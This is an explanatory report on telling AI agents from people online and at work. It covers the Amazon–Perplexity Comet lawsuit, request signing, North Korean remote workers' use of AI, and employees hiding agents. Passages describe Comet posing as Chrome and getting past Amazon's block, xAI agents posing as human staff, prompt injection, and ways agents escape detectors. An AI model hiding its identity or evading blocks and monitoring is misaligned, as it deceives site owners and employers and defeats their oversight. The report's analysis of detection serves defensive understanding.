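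Amazon noticed Comet's Assistant in the store shortly before August 4, 2025. Browsers send a line of text naming themselves, called a user-agent string, with every request, and Comet's was the same as Google Chrome's. In its complaint, which PPC Land quotes, Amazon said its engineers "spent significant time conducting a forensic analysis" to separate Comet's browser fingerprint from those of ordinary customers. On August 19 Amazon blocked the Assistant from customers' accounts. Within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version of Comet that got past the block.

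Most of these details come from Amazon, but the main one, that Perplexity chose not to identify the Assistant through a user-agent string, seems reliable. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), a summary of the later appeals ruling, describes that choice as the core of the dispute.

Amazon sued Perplexity on November 4, 2025. On March 9, 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction (a temporary order while a case continues) that barred Comet's agents from the password-protected parts of Amazon's site. The order never took effect. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused it about a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). The court vacated the order on August 4.

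Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" for AI agents, as MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026) reports. On September 10 the court rejected Amazon's latest bid and left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The August ruling had sent the lawsuit back to the district court, where Amazon could still pursue it.

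### Whose permission counts

Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 law against hacking that also lets victims sue. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, or exceeded its authorization, and obtained information that way. It also had to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

Amazon could easily show a loss, because Judge Chesney counted the hours its staff had spent detecting and blocking Comet as one. A lack of authorization was harder to show, because customers had given the Assistant access to their accounts. PPC Land (2026) quotes the judge's finding that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". She concluded that Perplexity probably needed both.

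Her main precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision about a company that used people's Facebook accounts with their consent. The court held that the users' consent was no longer enough once Facebook had expressly told the company to stop.

The appeals court concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. If Perplexity didn't access them, it doesn't matter under the CFAA whether it had permission, so the court didn't decide whether a customer's permission is enough for an AI agent. *Power Ventures* is therefore still good law. The court distinguished it partly because that decision dealt mostly with authorization and only briefly with access.

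### Why the court said the customer was accessing the site

The ruling depended on how Comet works. The judges used a description from a brief supporting Perplexity, EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible Data Collection* (2026). They found it consistent with both companies' accounts, according to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. A purchase goes roughly like this:

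1. The customer logs in to Amazon through Comet. Amazon sends the browser a cookie, a string of characters that the browser returns with later requests so that Amazon recognizes the customer.
2. The customer asks for batteries. The Assistant, which runs on the customer's computer, takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions, such as which link to click.
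4. The Assistant follows them, and the browser requests the next page from Amazon, with the cookie attached.

Amazon receives requests from the customer's computer, never from Perplexity's servers. The cookie links those requests to a login but does not show whether the customer or the assistant is choosing the batteries.

The court took "access" to mean entering a computer system. The CFAA applies to "whoever" does this, which the court read as a person, and the court considered the Assistant a tool. Amazon argued that Perplexity's servers played an active role because they directed the Assistant inside customers' accounts. The judges replied that receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not by themselves amount to entering Amazon's servers.

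They also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favor. They worried that Amazon's interpretation could make customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity get in. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason as its CFAA claim.

The ruling concerns who accesses Amazon, not who chooses the products. Legally, the customer is still the person accessing Amazon, even when an agent is operating the account. The Assistant may, for example, compare twenty packs of batteries and pick one while the customer does something else.

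The court limited its decision to "access" under these two laws and to the evidence about Comet. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court as writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". The court also judged only whether Amazon was likely to win and made no final decision on the claims.

Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* points out that the result could be different for an agent with more autonomy, or for one whose maker's servers contact the website directly. The second case could matter a great deal, since some agents use a browser on their maker's servers instead of the customer's computer. Perplexity's 2024 service, which bought goods through accounts it managed itself, might also have been harder to defend.

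Amazon can still make rules for its customers through its terms of service, and the court left open other claims against Perplexity. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks in comments on McCarthy's post whether Amazon could now sue the customers. He thinks websites need some legal way to keep out visitors they have clearly refused, but people could get into serious trouble if they had to check every site's rules before using it.

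### What each company gains

Amazon said that a user-agent string identifying the Assistant would let Amazon block it, which gave Perplexity a simple reason not to identify it. Perplexity told the district court that an injunction would take away its "first-mover advantage" in AI-assisted shopping. In the *FP-Agent* tests, Cloudflare's tools probably blocked Manus because it identified itself. If stores block only agents that identify themselves, companies whose agents don't will have an advantage.

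Amazon's stated reasons were security and the quality of shopping. Kaba cited reports that Comet was vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that an agent mistakes for its user's instructions. A successful attack inside a customer's account could expose private data. Kaba also wrote that Comet might not choose the best price and did not let customers add a product to an existing delivery. These concerns are plausible, but the appeals court thought the evidence of irreparable harm was weak. It noted that customers who chose to use the Assistant would probably blame it for a bad purchase.

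Amazon also has advertising to protect. It earned $17.7 billion from ads in the third quarter of 2025, and its advertisers pay for people to see them. Amazon said in its complaint that it has to filter out ads shown to agents before it bills advertisers. Every purchase that moves from a person to an agent may reduce the number of ads it can charge for. Perplexity accused Amazon of being "more interested in serving you ads" (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). Amazon also has its own shopping assistant, Rufus. EFF argued that letting website owners police such tools would harm competition.

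A block on Comet would protect customers from a hijacked agent and Amazon from a competitor, so the block alone can't show which reason mattered more. Perplexity also has an interest in advertising. In late 2024 its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, described a future in which merchants compete for the attention of AI agents instead of people.

Agents may have less reason to hide from other stores, since an agent loses little by identifying itself to a store that wants its business. Chris Jones of PSE Consulting, quoted in September 2025 research cited by PPC Land, said almost all the merchants his firm speaks to are keen to work with agents.

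### User-agent strings and signed requests

The simplest way for an agent to identify itself is to put its name in the user-agent string. But anyone can change the string with a line of code, so an agent can pose as Chrome, and an unknown bot can pose as a well-known agent.

An agent may also have an innocent reason to use Chrome's string. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, note that an agent running on Chromium, the open-source software behind Chrome, may try to look like Chromium so that pages display correctly. Comet runs on Chromium, but Amazon objected that other browsers with agents use their own strings.

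Meunier, of Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, propose a more reliable method called Web Bot Auth. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, adopted their draft on September 1, 2026. The agent's maker creates signatures with a private cryptographic key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check them with the matching public key.

Suppose the account manager has an agent confirm delivery dates on the manufacturer's ordering site. The agent comes from a company whose website is agent.example.

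1. The company creates the two keys and publishes the public one at a web address on agent.example.
2. When the agent requests a page, it uses the private key to sign parts of the request. These must include at least the site's name or the full address of the page.
3. The agent sends the request with the signature and the web address of the public key.
4. The manufacturer's server fetches the public key, or uses a copy it already has.
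5. The server checks the signature. The check fails if someone has changed the signed parts or used a different private key.
6. The manufacturer decides whether to allow, limit or block the agent.

A bot that falsely claims to come from agent.example fails at the fifth step because it lacks the private key. The manufacturer does not need an earlier agreement with the company. The company can replace its keys and keep the same identity because its web address does not change.

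Signing requests is harder for browsers like Comet, because their requests leave from the customer's computer. If the private key is stored there, someone could copy it and sign requests as Comet. If Perplexity keeps the key on its own servers, those servers have to help sign every request. That would involve Perplexity more closely in each visit to Amazon, which might matter under the appeals court's reasoning.

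### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the right private key signed the request, so the manufacturer can recognize the same agent service from one visit to the next. It can also see which requests within a session came from the agent, if the agent signs all of its own requests and none of the account manager's. This would reveal handovers between the two, which session averages can hide.

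The signature does not prove that the account manager asked for anything. A thief with her password could direct the same company's agent to her account, and the agent's signatures would be just as valid. Meunier and Major state that a signature does not show who operates the agent, whether it is harmless or whether anyone authorized the request. To check that she gave permission, the manufacturer would need more, such as the access tokens naming both user and agent that *Identity Management for Agentic AI* recommends.

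Signing is also voluntary. Meunier and Major designed the method for honest agents whose makers want websites to recognize them, and a maker can leave an agent's requests unsigned or start again under a new web address. A website therefore can't tell from a missing signature whether the visitor is a person using an ordinary browser or an agent whose maker prefers not to identify it.

The more agents sign their requests, the more likely it is that an unsigned session is run by a person. Suppose agents run 1,000 of the 10,000 sessions on a site and sign their requests in 400 of them. Agents then run 600 of the 9,600 unsigned sessions, or about 6 percent, compared with 10 percent of all sessions. If the site blocks signed agents and their makers respond by no longer signing, the share of unsigned sessions run by agents goes back up to 10 percent. The site would have to detect agents by their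 behavior again, unless a law required agents to identify themselves.

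## North Korean remote workers and the limits of identity checks

North Korea has placed thousands of IT workers in remote jobs at Western companies under false identities. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) estimates that the North Korean government takes 85 to 90 percent of the money they bring in. An employer can check a new employee's passport and supply the laptop, so it should know more than a website does about who is using an account. These workers are human, but their success shows how little an identity check can reveal about who does a job.

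### How the scheme works

The workers, most of whom live in North Korea, China or Russia, need identities that fit the jobs they want. They steal these identities, rent them from their owners or invent them with forged documents. According to Microsoft's *Jasper Sleet*, staffing agencies are the workers' easiest way into a company.

After hiring one of these workers, the company sends a laptop to what it believes is the worker's home. A paid helper lives there, plugs the laptop in and keeps it online. The worker controls it from abroad, either with remote desktop software or with a small device that plugs into the laptop and acts as its keyboard, screen and mouse. The company sees its own laptop logging in from the address it expects.

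A home that hosts many such laptops is called a laptop farm. Christina Chapman ran one in Arizona that used the stolen identities of 68 Americans and reached more than 300 organizations, NBC News reported. She was sentenced to more than eight years in prison. The largest farm the FBI had found held about 100 laptops, according to Asia Business Daily's *Using AI to Answer Interview Questions and Alter Faces*. The workers now prefer more farms with fewer laptops in each, so they lose less in a single raid. Reddy (2026) reports in *US announces sweeping crackdown on North Koreans working for American IT firms* that on October 13, 2026, the US government announced charges against 14 people and the seizure of 187 devices.

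Several people may share one job. In *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations*, McKenzie (2026) describes joining a group's Slack workspaces under cover and following a recruit called Jasmine. The group had chosen Jasmine, who had no technical skills, as a "caller", someone who attends interviews and client meetings in good English while others do the technical work. The FBI reports that some workers subcontract entire jobs to freelancers, usually in South Asia or West Africa, paying them a fraction of the salary. A manager may therefore interview one person and receive another's work, even when no AI agent is involved.

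### The slow keystrokes at Amazon

In December 2025 Amazon's chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, disclosed that delayed keystrokes had exposed one of these workers. A staffing agency had supplied Amazon with a systems administrator who supposedly lived in Arizona, and Amazon had sent a laptop there. Keystrokes from the laptop took more than 110 milliseconds to reach Amazon's systems. The expected delay was a few dozen milliseconds, according to heise's *Fractions of a second betray North Koreans*.

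Underhill (2025) reports in *Amazon Detects North Korean IT Infiltrator via Latency Clues* that Amazon found someone controlling a worker's laptop remotely and traced the traffic to China. The laptop had no access to sensitive systems, so security staff could watch the worker for a few days before ending the job.

The keystrokes were slow because a person was controlling the laptop from far away, so the case doesn't show that Amazon's method would detect an AI agent. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a route of 10,000 kilometers adds at least 50 milliseconds each way. An agent running on the laptop in Arizona would add no such delay. It might have to wait for a model in a distant data center, but that would cause pauses between actions instead of slowing every keystroke. Neither Underhill nor heise explains how Amazon timed keystrokes that began on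 a computer it didn't control.

A bad home connection can also cause delays, so Amazon needed other evidence. Schmidt said Amazon would not have found the worker if it hadn't been looking for North Koreans. It had blocked more than 1,800 attempts by North Koreans to get hired since April 2024, and its staff knew which schools and former employers these applicants tended to list and which mistakes they made in English. Amazon says it has found no North Korean workers among its direct employees. Its hiring checks may be stricter than the agencies', or it may have missed some.

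### What AI does in these jobs

AI helps these workers build false identities. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) reports that they have asked chatbots to list names from a particular culture and to extract the required skills from job advertisements. OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025) describes suspected members of such schemes trying to automate the writing of résumés to match each advertisement. Okta's *How AI services power the DPRK’s IT contracting scams* found that the workers' helpers also used services that test a résumé against employers' screening software. Okta could see the helpers log in to these services but not what they did there, so part of its account is inference.

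The workers also use AI to change how they look and sound. They use the app Faceswap to put their own faces into stolen identity documents, and voice-changing software to disguise their accents. Okta says that people who were probably North Korean workers have used live face-altering video in interviews.

Recorded Future's *PurpleDelta's Fraudulent Employment Operations* draws on recordings that workers made of their own video calls. During interviews, they pasted transcribed questions into ChatGPT and read out the answers, often word for word and even when they were wrong. Some set up a separate chatbot for each false identity to keep its life story consistent.

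Once hired, North Korean remote workers use AI to do their jobs. Anthropic (2025) found that about 80 percent of their use of its model Claude was consistent with having a job. Most of this use was programming, especially the parts of websites and apps that users see. Anthropic concluded that these workers couldn't write basic code or professional messages without AI. That may overstate their dependence, because Anthropic saw what they asked Claude to do but not what they did without it. Some employers told Microsoft that such workers were among their most talented staff.

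AI makes it easier for one person to hold several jobs, for example by translating and summarizing messages to many accounts in one place. Recorded Future saw one worker manage at least four identities. In one recording, a worker was logged in as "Patrick", an employee of an AI company, while interviewing for a job elsewhere as "Michael Brown". But these workers still couldn't attend two meetings at once, and their managers complained about absences.

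### Has an agent ever done the whole job?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published case of an AI agent doing one of these jobs in full. Microsoft said in March 2026 that it had not seen attackers use agents on a large scale, mainly because the agents were unreliable and risky to use. One North Korean group had, however, used agent tools to create fake company websites and test malware. In October the FBI still said that human freelancers did the subcontracted work.

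This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. Microsoft's statement is nine months old, and the freelancers may use agents themselves. Investigators mostly look for false identities and remote access, so if an agent wrote all the code while a caller attended the meetings, they might uncover the scheme without learning who or what had done the work.

In the nearest case, Sulaiman Ghori, an engineer at the AI company xAI, said that it had tested AI agents as employees without telling the staff, according to Rude Vulture's *xAI Ran Secret Tests Where AI Pretended to Be Human Employees*. One agent invited a colleague to its desk, but nobody was there. The story rests on Ghori's account. The agents did not have to pass an identity check because xAI had placed them there itself.

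### Borrowing a real history

An invented applicant has no past, which can make an employer suspicious. In February, The Hacker News (2026) reported that North Korean workers had begun applying with the real LinkedIn accounts of people they were impersonating. Many of these profiles have verified work e-mail addresses and identity badges, which LinkedIn granted after checking the person being impersonated rather than the applicant.

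Security Alliance, the group that reported the tactic, recommends asking applicants to connect with the employer on LinkedIn to show they control the account. This catches applicants who have only copied or linked to someone else's profile. It fails if the applicant has hijacked the account, as ITPro's *Fake North Korean IT workers are rampant on LinkedIn* describes, or is renting it.

North Korean remote workers often rent other people's accounts. The FBI says they pay to use social media and professional accounts with years of genuine activity. Recorded Future found a message offering freelancers 10 percent of the earnings for lending their accounts on Upwork, a freelance hiring site, and giving remote access to their computers. A client who hires through such an account sees the good work history and familiar computer of the person who rented them out.

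Comparing an account's behavior with its past, as COMPA did on Twitter, could reveal that an Upwork account has a new operator. The method is less useful to an employer, whose records begin on the worker's first day. If the same impostor has done the job from the start, those records contain no change to detect, though they may show one if an agent later replaces the impostor.

### Which signals would survive an agent

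Investigators use many signs to identify North Korean remote workers. The table gives a judgment of what would happen to each sign if an AI agent replaced the human operator. These judgments are based on what causes each sign, and no study has tested them.

| Signal | Cause with a human operator | If an agent does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Slow keystrokes, foreign internet addresses | The operator is far away | Disappears if the agent runs on the laptop |
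| Remote-control software or devices | The operator needs to use the laptop | Remains only if the agent runs on another computer |
| Reused photos, phone numbers and bank accounts | One group runs many identities | Remains, since someone still has to get hired and paid |
| Awkward English | The operator is writing in a foreign language | Mostly disappears, as it already does when workers use AI |
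| Missed meetings, camera always off | The operator has other jobs or the wrong face | Remains unless a stand-in attends |
| Different people at different times of day | A team shares the account | Disappears if one agent does all the work |
| Extremely long working hours | A team shares the account | Remains, and may become more obvious |

The signals most likely to remain useful are signs of a false identity. They would help an employer find an agent that a North Korean group had placed in a job, but not one that a genuine employee was using. To detect the agent itself, the employer would need other evidence, such as the typing and mouse movements that revealed agents in laboratory tests. But OpenAI found suspected North Korean workers asking for help with programs that move the mouse automatically.

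Data leaving the laptop is a less certain sign. The FBI says that most of these workers must record their screens to prove that they are working, so they almost always take company data. An agent has no supervisor who requires such recordings, but it may send screenshots to its model, as Comet does.

The FBI warns that no single sign is reliable and that strict controls carry "unusually high risks" of false positives. It recommends combining weak signs, an approach it calls "identity in depth". If the signs are independent, each one multiplies the odds by its own likelihood ratio:

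$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times \text{LR}_1\times \text{LR}_2\times \text{LR}_3$$

Suppose 1 in 1,000 remote employees is part of the scheme, and each of three signs is ten times as common among them as among other remote employees. One sign raises the probability to about 1 percent, and all three would raise it to about 50 percent if the signs were independent. The true probability would be lower because they are not fully independent. For example, an honest programmer who uses a virtual private network, which hides a computer's location, may also like remote desktop software. Microsoft uses software to combine such signs and pick out suspicious accounts, which analysts review before the company warns a customer.

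### Documents, video and meetings

A document check compares an applicant's details with official records or with the photograph on an identity card. It can catch an invented identity, but a stolen one can pass because it belongs to a real person. In 2025 a worker who called himself Trevor Roth got a job at the security company Exabeam after passing a video interview, a background check and validation of his I-9, the US form that confirms the right to work. TechTarget's *How AI caught a malicious North Korean insider at Exabeam* reports that software that monitored behavior on the company's network later exposed him.

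Live video lets an interviewer compare an applicant's face with the identity documents. Microsoft advises interviewers to look for faults in the image when the person moves quickly, the lighting changes or an object passes in front of the face. These tests may stop working as face-altering software improves, and they don't detect a hired stand-in who shows their own face. Workers also adapt to such checks. In September 2024 British officials listed refusal to appear on video as a warning sign, but the workers Recorded Future studied were willing to appear on camera.

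In-person interviews defeat face-altering software, but someone else can attend in the worker's place. In July 2026 eleven governments, listed in Baker McKenzie's *Multiple Governments Issue Joint Alert on North Korean IT Workers*, urged companies that run online job platforms to tighten their identity checks, for example by requiring in-person interviews. Their *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026) also warns that North Korean workers use proxies for interviews and for "in-person contact". According to the FBI, helpers have taken urine tests and submitted fingerprints for them. A fingerprint check identifies the person scanned, but that person may never do any of the work.

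### Personhood credentials

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood Credentials*, propose a way for people to prove online that they are human without revealing who they are. A system could work like this:

1. An issuer, such as a government, checks that the applicant is a real person who doesn't already have one of its credentials.
2. The person's phone stores the credential and a secret number.
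3. When a website asks for proof, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation showing that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one.
4. The phone also gives the website a pseudonym that it uses nowhere else.

A common way to make the pseudonym is to compute $p=H(s,w)$, where $s$ is the secret number, $w$ is the website's name and $H$ is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A person always gets the same pseudonym on a given website, so the website can refuse them a second account. Two websites get different pseudonyms for the same person and can't tell that both belong to one person.

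Requiring such a credential would hinder a group that runs 22 identities on one freelance platform, because it would need credentials from 22 people. But the group already recruits people to lend their identities. Recorded Future found advertisements offering people 10 to 15 percent of the income for opening accounts on its behalf, and the group could rent credentials the same way. The privacy protection would also stop four employers from noticing that four of their workers were using the same credential. Employers usually need a legal name for tax purposes, so a credential that hides it adds little to an ordinary job application.

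A personhood credential also doesn't stop its owner from letting an agent use the account. Adler and colleagues suggest that people could use their credentials to vouch for agents acting on their behalf. This would show that a real person is behind the agent, which is useful if the agent causes harm, but it requires the agent to identify itself.

World ID, the best-known system of this kind, launched in 2023, before the proposal, and came to the United States in 2025. A device scans a person's irises to check that they have not enrolled before. EU countries must offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026. These let people prove facts such as their age without showing a whole identity card, but they don't by themselves limit people to one account per website.

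### Checking the person during the work

The FBI recommends repeating identity checks throughout employment. This helps if the person who enrolled has disappeared, but a helper who is still being paid can come back for each check. According to Okta, the services helpers are alleged to have provided include logging in on the worker's behalf.

A manager can learn more by checking an employee's identity and work together. She might call without warning, ask him to share his screen, and have him explain and change code he submitted that morning. A caller like Jasmine would struggle. Someone reading from a chatbot might keep up for a while, and a skilled programmer who had carefully reviewed an agent's code could pass easily. The test shows whether the employee understands the work, which may matter more to the manager than who typed it.

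Identity checks still make the North Korean scheme more expensive, because each one gives the workers another reason to pay a helper. Police can also arrest helpers who live in their country. But a genuine employee who hands her work to an AI agent doesn't need a helper, because she can pass every check herself.

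## Employees who hand their own work to AI agents

In 2012 Verizon's security team investigated a software developer at a US infrastructure company who was secretly paying a firm in China to do his job. The team published the case in January 2013 and called him Bob. Bob really was the person his employer had hired, unlike the North Korean workers.

Remote staff logged in through a virtual private network (VPN), using a small device called a security token. Bob, an employee who outsourced his job to a firm in China, sent his token there by FedEx, according to Verizon's account, quoted in HotHardware's *Man Outsources His Own Critical Security Job To China; Pays Out-Of-Pocket*. He paid the firm less than a fifth of his six-figure salary and kept the rest.

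CIO reported that the company's security staff began monitoring the VPN's logs in May 2012 and noticed an open connection. It came from the city of Shenyang and used Bob's credentials. The Next Web (2013) adds that the logs went back six months and showed the connection almost every day, sometimes for the whole workday. According to New Hampshire Public Radio (2013), the company suspected malware, but investigators found hundreds of PDF files from an outside contractor. The company fired Bob for breaking its policies, according to The Next Web's *Verizon investigator* (2013).

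Bob's work had given his managers no reason for suspicion, and his performance reviews rated him the best developer in the building quarter after quarter. He was caught through the logs only because the people doing his work were in another country. An AI agent on his own computer would not have left that clue.

Some employees now delegate to agents openly, and their colleagues don't always like it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that many people there connect ChatGPT to Slack, a workplace chat service. He added that people "really don't like" it when a coworker's ChatGPT asks them for help, even with work they would happily do for the coworker (quoted in Willison, 2026). This is one executive's impression, but it suggests a reason to hide an agent, because colleagues may be more helpful if they think the request comes from a person.

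### Traces on a company computer

An agent that runs on an employee's laptop leaves traces there. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes Agent Detector, an open-source Windows program that looks for agents the employer hasn't approved.

The researchers sort agents and related software into nine classes. Some are commercial products, such as desktop assistants, AI browsers and coding tools, and others are scripts that employees write themselves. This software can leave traces in six layers: the program's name and publisher, its running processes, its network connections, installation records, configuration files and usage history. On the test laptop, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code left traces in all six. A short home-made script left only two traces: a connection to Anthropic's servers and a command shell (a program that carries out typed commands).

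A detector could flag any program that keeps an internet connection open and runs commands. That would catch a home-made agent script, but also what Canale and Soulis call its behavioral twin, ordinary automation that behaves the same way. For example, an agent script might contact a language model every five seconds and run a command each time. If its author changes the web address to that of a catalog of Python software, the script becomes ordinary automation, but its processes, commands and connection timing stay the same.

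If $\beta$ stands for everything observable about a program's behavior, a detector $f$ that uses only behavior must treat the two alike:

$$\beta(\text{agent})=\beta(\text{twin})\;\Rightarrow\;f(\beta(\text{agent}))=f(\beta(\text{twin}))$$

It therefore either misses the agent or wrongly flags the twin. The tests with typing and mouse movement were easier because they compared software with people. Real agents may differ from other software in ways the twins don't, such as by running a command just after a model finishes its answer. Canale and Soulis accept that a more sophisticated behavioral detector might use such clues.

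Agent Detector instead checks which service a program is contacting. Windows keeps a DNS cache, a temporary list of websites the computer has looked up and their numerical addresses. Agent Detector compares the program's connections with this list and with its own catalog of AI services. Anthropic publishes a range of addresses used only for its models, so Agent Detector can recognize those without the cache. If a program contacts a model and has started a command shell, Agent Detector reports it as a probable agent.

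### How well the detector worked

Canale and Soulis tested Agent Detector on one laptop with 12 synthetic agents and 9 harmless programs, running each test five times. The agents ran harmless commands and contacted real AI services with invalid passwords, so no model answered. The harmless programs included three behavioral twins and five common programming tasks, such as installing software. In the table, a program counts as flagged if the detector flagged it in most of the five runs.

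| Detection method | Agents flagged, of 12 | Harmless programs flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Names of known AI programs | 0 | 0 |
| Behavior, in programs that run scripts | 9 | 4 |
| Behavior, in any program | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Both behavioral rules flagged all three twins and a routine software installation. The broader rule also flagged the laptop's code editor and Windows' own desktop program.

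Agent Detector's perfect score is less impressive than it looks. Canale and Soulis had corrected earlier versions after they failed some of the same tests, and two of the agents triggered an alarm in only three of the five runs. The test also included only nine harmless programs, too few to establish a low false positive rate.

Agent Detector also benefited from timing, because each scan ran within seconds of an agent starting. In normal use it scans once an hour, but DNS cache entries expired within five minutes. An hourly scan will therefore usually miss an agent that keeps one connection open to OpenAI or another service that has no published addresses of its own.

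Canale and Soulis also scanned an agent that connected intermittently to Anthropic, and found it in 15 of 40 randomly timed scans. If each scan independently had that same chance of finding such an agent, hourly scans while it worked an eight-hour day would find it at least once about 98 percent of the time.

Agent Detector missed an agent that ran for only five seconds, one inside a virtual machine, and one that reached its model through an unfamiliar web address written into its code. It can't detect agents on personal devices or agents that run entirely on a provider's servers. An account manager who connects a cloud agent to her company mailbox may therefore leave nothing on her laptop that the tool could detect.

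Agent Detector also can't detect when an employee uses an approved AI service for more than her employer intended, because it checks which tool is present but not what she asks the tool to do. If the company has approved an assistant for polishing emails and she uses it to answer all her customers, Agent Detector will still report an approved tool.

### How many people hide their AI use

Surveys show that hiding AI use at work is common, though they don't measure how many people have handed their jobs to agents. Canale and Soulis cite a 2024 study by Microsoft and LinkedIn and a 2025 global study. TechRadar's *I've just done about 2 weeks' work in an hour* reports on a large UK survey that the consulting firm Deloitte released in 2026. Deloitte also asked a much smaller UK sample about automating parts of their jobs.

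| Survey | Sample | What people reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and LinkedIn, 2024 | 31,000 people | Reluctance to admit using AI for their most important tasks | 52% of those using AI at work |
| Global study, 2025 | 48,000 people | Avoiding revealing when they had used AI | 61% of employees |
| Global study, 2025 | 48,000 people | Using AI in ways that break their employer's policies | 44% of employees |
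| Deloitte's large UK survey, 2026 | 25,000 workers | Using generative AI without their employer's knowledge | Nearly a third of users |
| Deloitte's small UK sample, 2025 | 345 responses | Automating part of their job with AI, "often" without their employer's knowledge | 44% of workers |

The questions differ too much for these figures to show a trend. For example, someone can avoid mentioning AI to colleagues even though her employer knows she uses it. In the large Deloitte survey, two-thirds of workers had used generative AI for work. If nearly a third of them did so without their employer's knowledge, that is about a fifth of all workers.

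The question about automation comes closest to measuring delegation, but "often" could mean almost any share, and automating part of a job might only mean having a model summarize meetings. None of these percentages can be used as the base rate of employees who have an agent do their work. People who hide AI use from their employer may also hide it from a survey, which would make the figures too low.

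### The cost of admitting it

People who disclose that they use AI tend to be trusted less. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments, with more than 5,000 participants, comparing people and organizations that disclosed their AI use with others that didn't. In these experiments, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), students trusted a professor 16 percent less after learning that the professor used AI for grading, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 percent less after the designers disclosed using AI.

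Disclosing AI use reduced trust even when people said they had used it only for proofreading or that a human had checked the result. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. Schilke and Reimann attribute this to a feeling that using AI isn't a legitimate way to do the work. The loss of trust was smaller among people with favorable views of technology, but it didn't disappear.

Trust fell even further when someone else exposed the AI use. An employee therefore has to weigh a certain loss of trust if she discloses against a larger loss if she is caught. Suppose trust in an account manager would fall 18 points if she disclosed her agent and 40 points if someone else exposed it, and that she has a 10 percent chance of being caught. The 40 points and the 10 percent are invented for illustration.

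| Choice | Cost if nobody exposes her | Cost if somebody does | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Conceal | 0 | 40 | 0.10 × 40 = 4 |

She loses fewer points on average by concealing her AI use as long as the chance of exposure is below 18/40, or 45 percent. At a 10 percent chance, disclosure would become the better choice only if she lost more than 180 points when exposed or fewer than 4 when she disclosed. Raising the chance of exposure requires more monitoring, and harsher penalties also hurt people whom a detector flags by mistake. Ober reports that Schilke and Reimann recommend making AI use seem normal and legitimate at work, which would reduce what employees lose by disclosing it.

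An employee who hides her use of an agent may be more concerned about her job and pay than about trust. Bob kept more than four-fifths of his salary by staying quiet. If she reveals that an agent can do her job, she gives her employer a reason to run it without her.

Other research mostly agrees that disclosing AI use leads to harsher judgments, but the effect depends on what people are judging. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites an experiment by Rae in which readers trusted the quality of a text equally whether or not its creator had used AI, but thought less of the creator's qualifications and effort. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) cites evidence of similar penalties for news, but both positive and negative effects for advertising, and notes that this evidence comes from American, Dutch and British samples.

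If many employees secretly use agents, customers may also begin to doubt messages from honest colleagues. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) describes earlier work by Jakesch and colleagues, who found that readers trusted text less when they suspected AI had written it, even when people had written all of it.

### When the company calls an agent an employee

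Some companies openly include AI agents among their staff. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, and 23 percent said their companies listed AI agents on organizational or workflow charts. The researchers, from Boston University and the consulting firm BCG, then tested whether calling an agent an employee changes how managers check its work.

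Wiles and colleagues gave each manager 20 minutes to find errors in up to five job descriptions or budget documents. Managers in the same field received the same documents. The researchers told one group that the managers had used an AI tool to draft the documents, another that an AI employee called "ALEX-3" had drafted them, and a third that a human employee called Alex had drafted them. The analysis covered 813 managers.

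Across all 813, calling the AI an employee had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes. Effects appeared only among managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their charts. For those managers, the approximate results were:

| Outcome | Told "AI tool" | Told "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the review (F1 score) | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Asked for another review when an unnecessary one would cost them | 50% | 72% |
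| Responsibility they assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Responsibility they assigned to the AI system | 19% | 27% |

The fall in accuracy is about 16 percent. If 23 percent of the 813 managers came from companies that list agents, this subgroup had only about 190 people, or about 60 for each description of the author. The evidence is strongest for the extra requests for review and weaker for the shift in responsibility. These companies also tend to be larger and are more often in technology, though Wiles and colleagues found that neither size nor industry reproduced the pattern.

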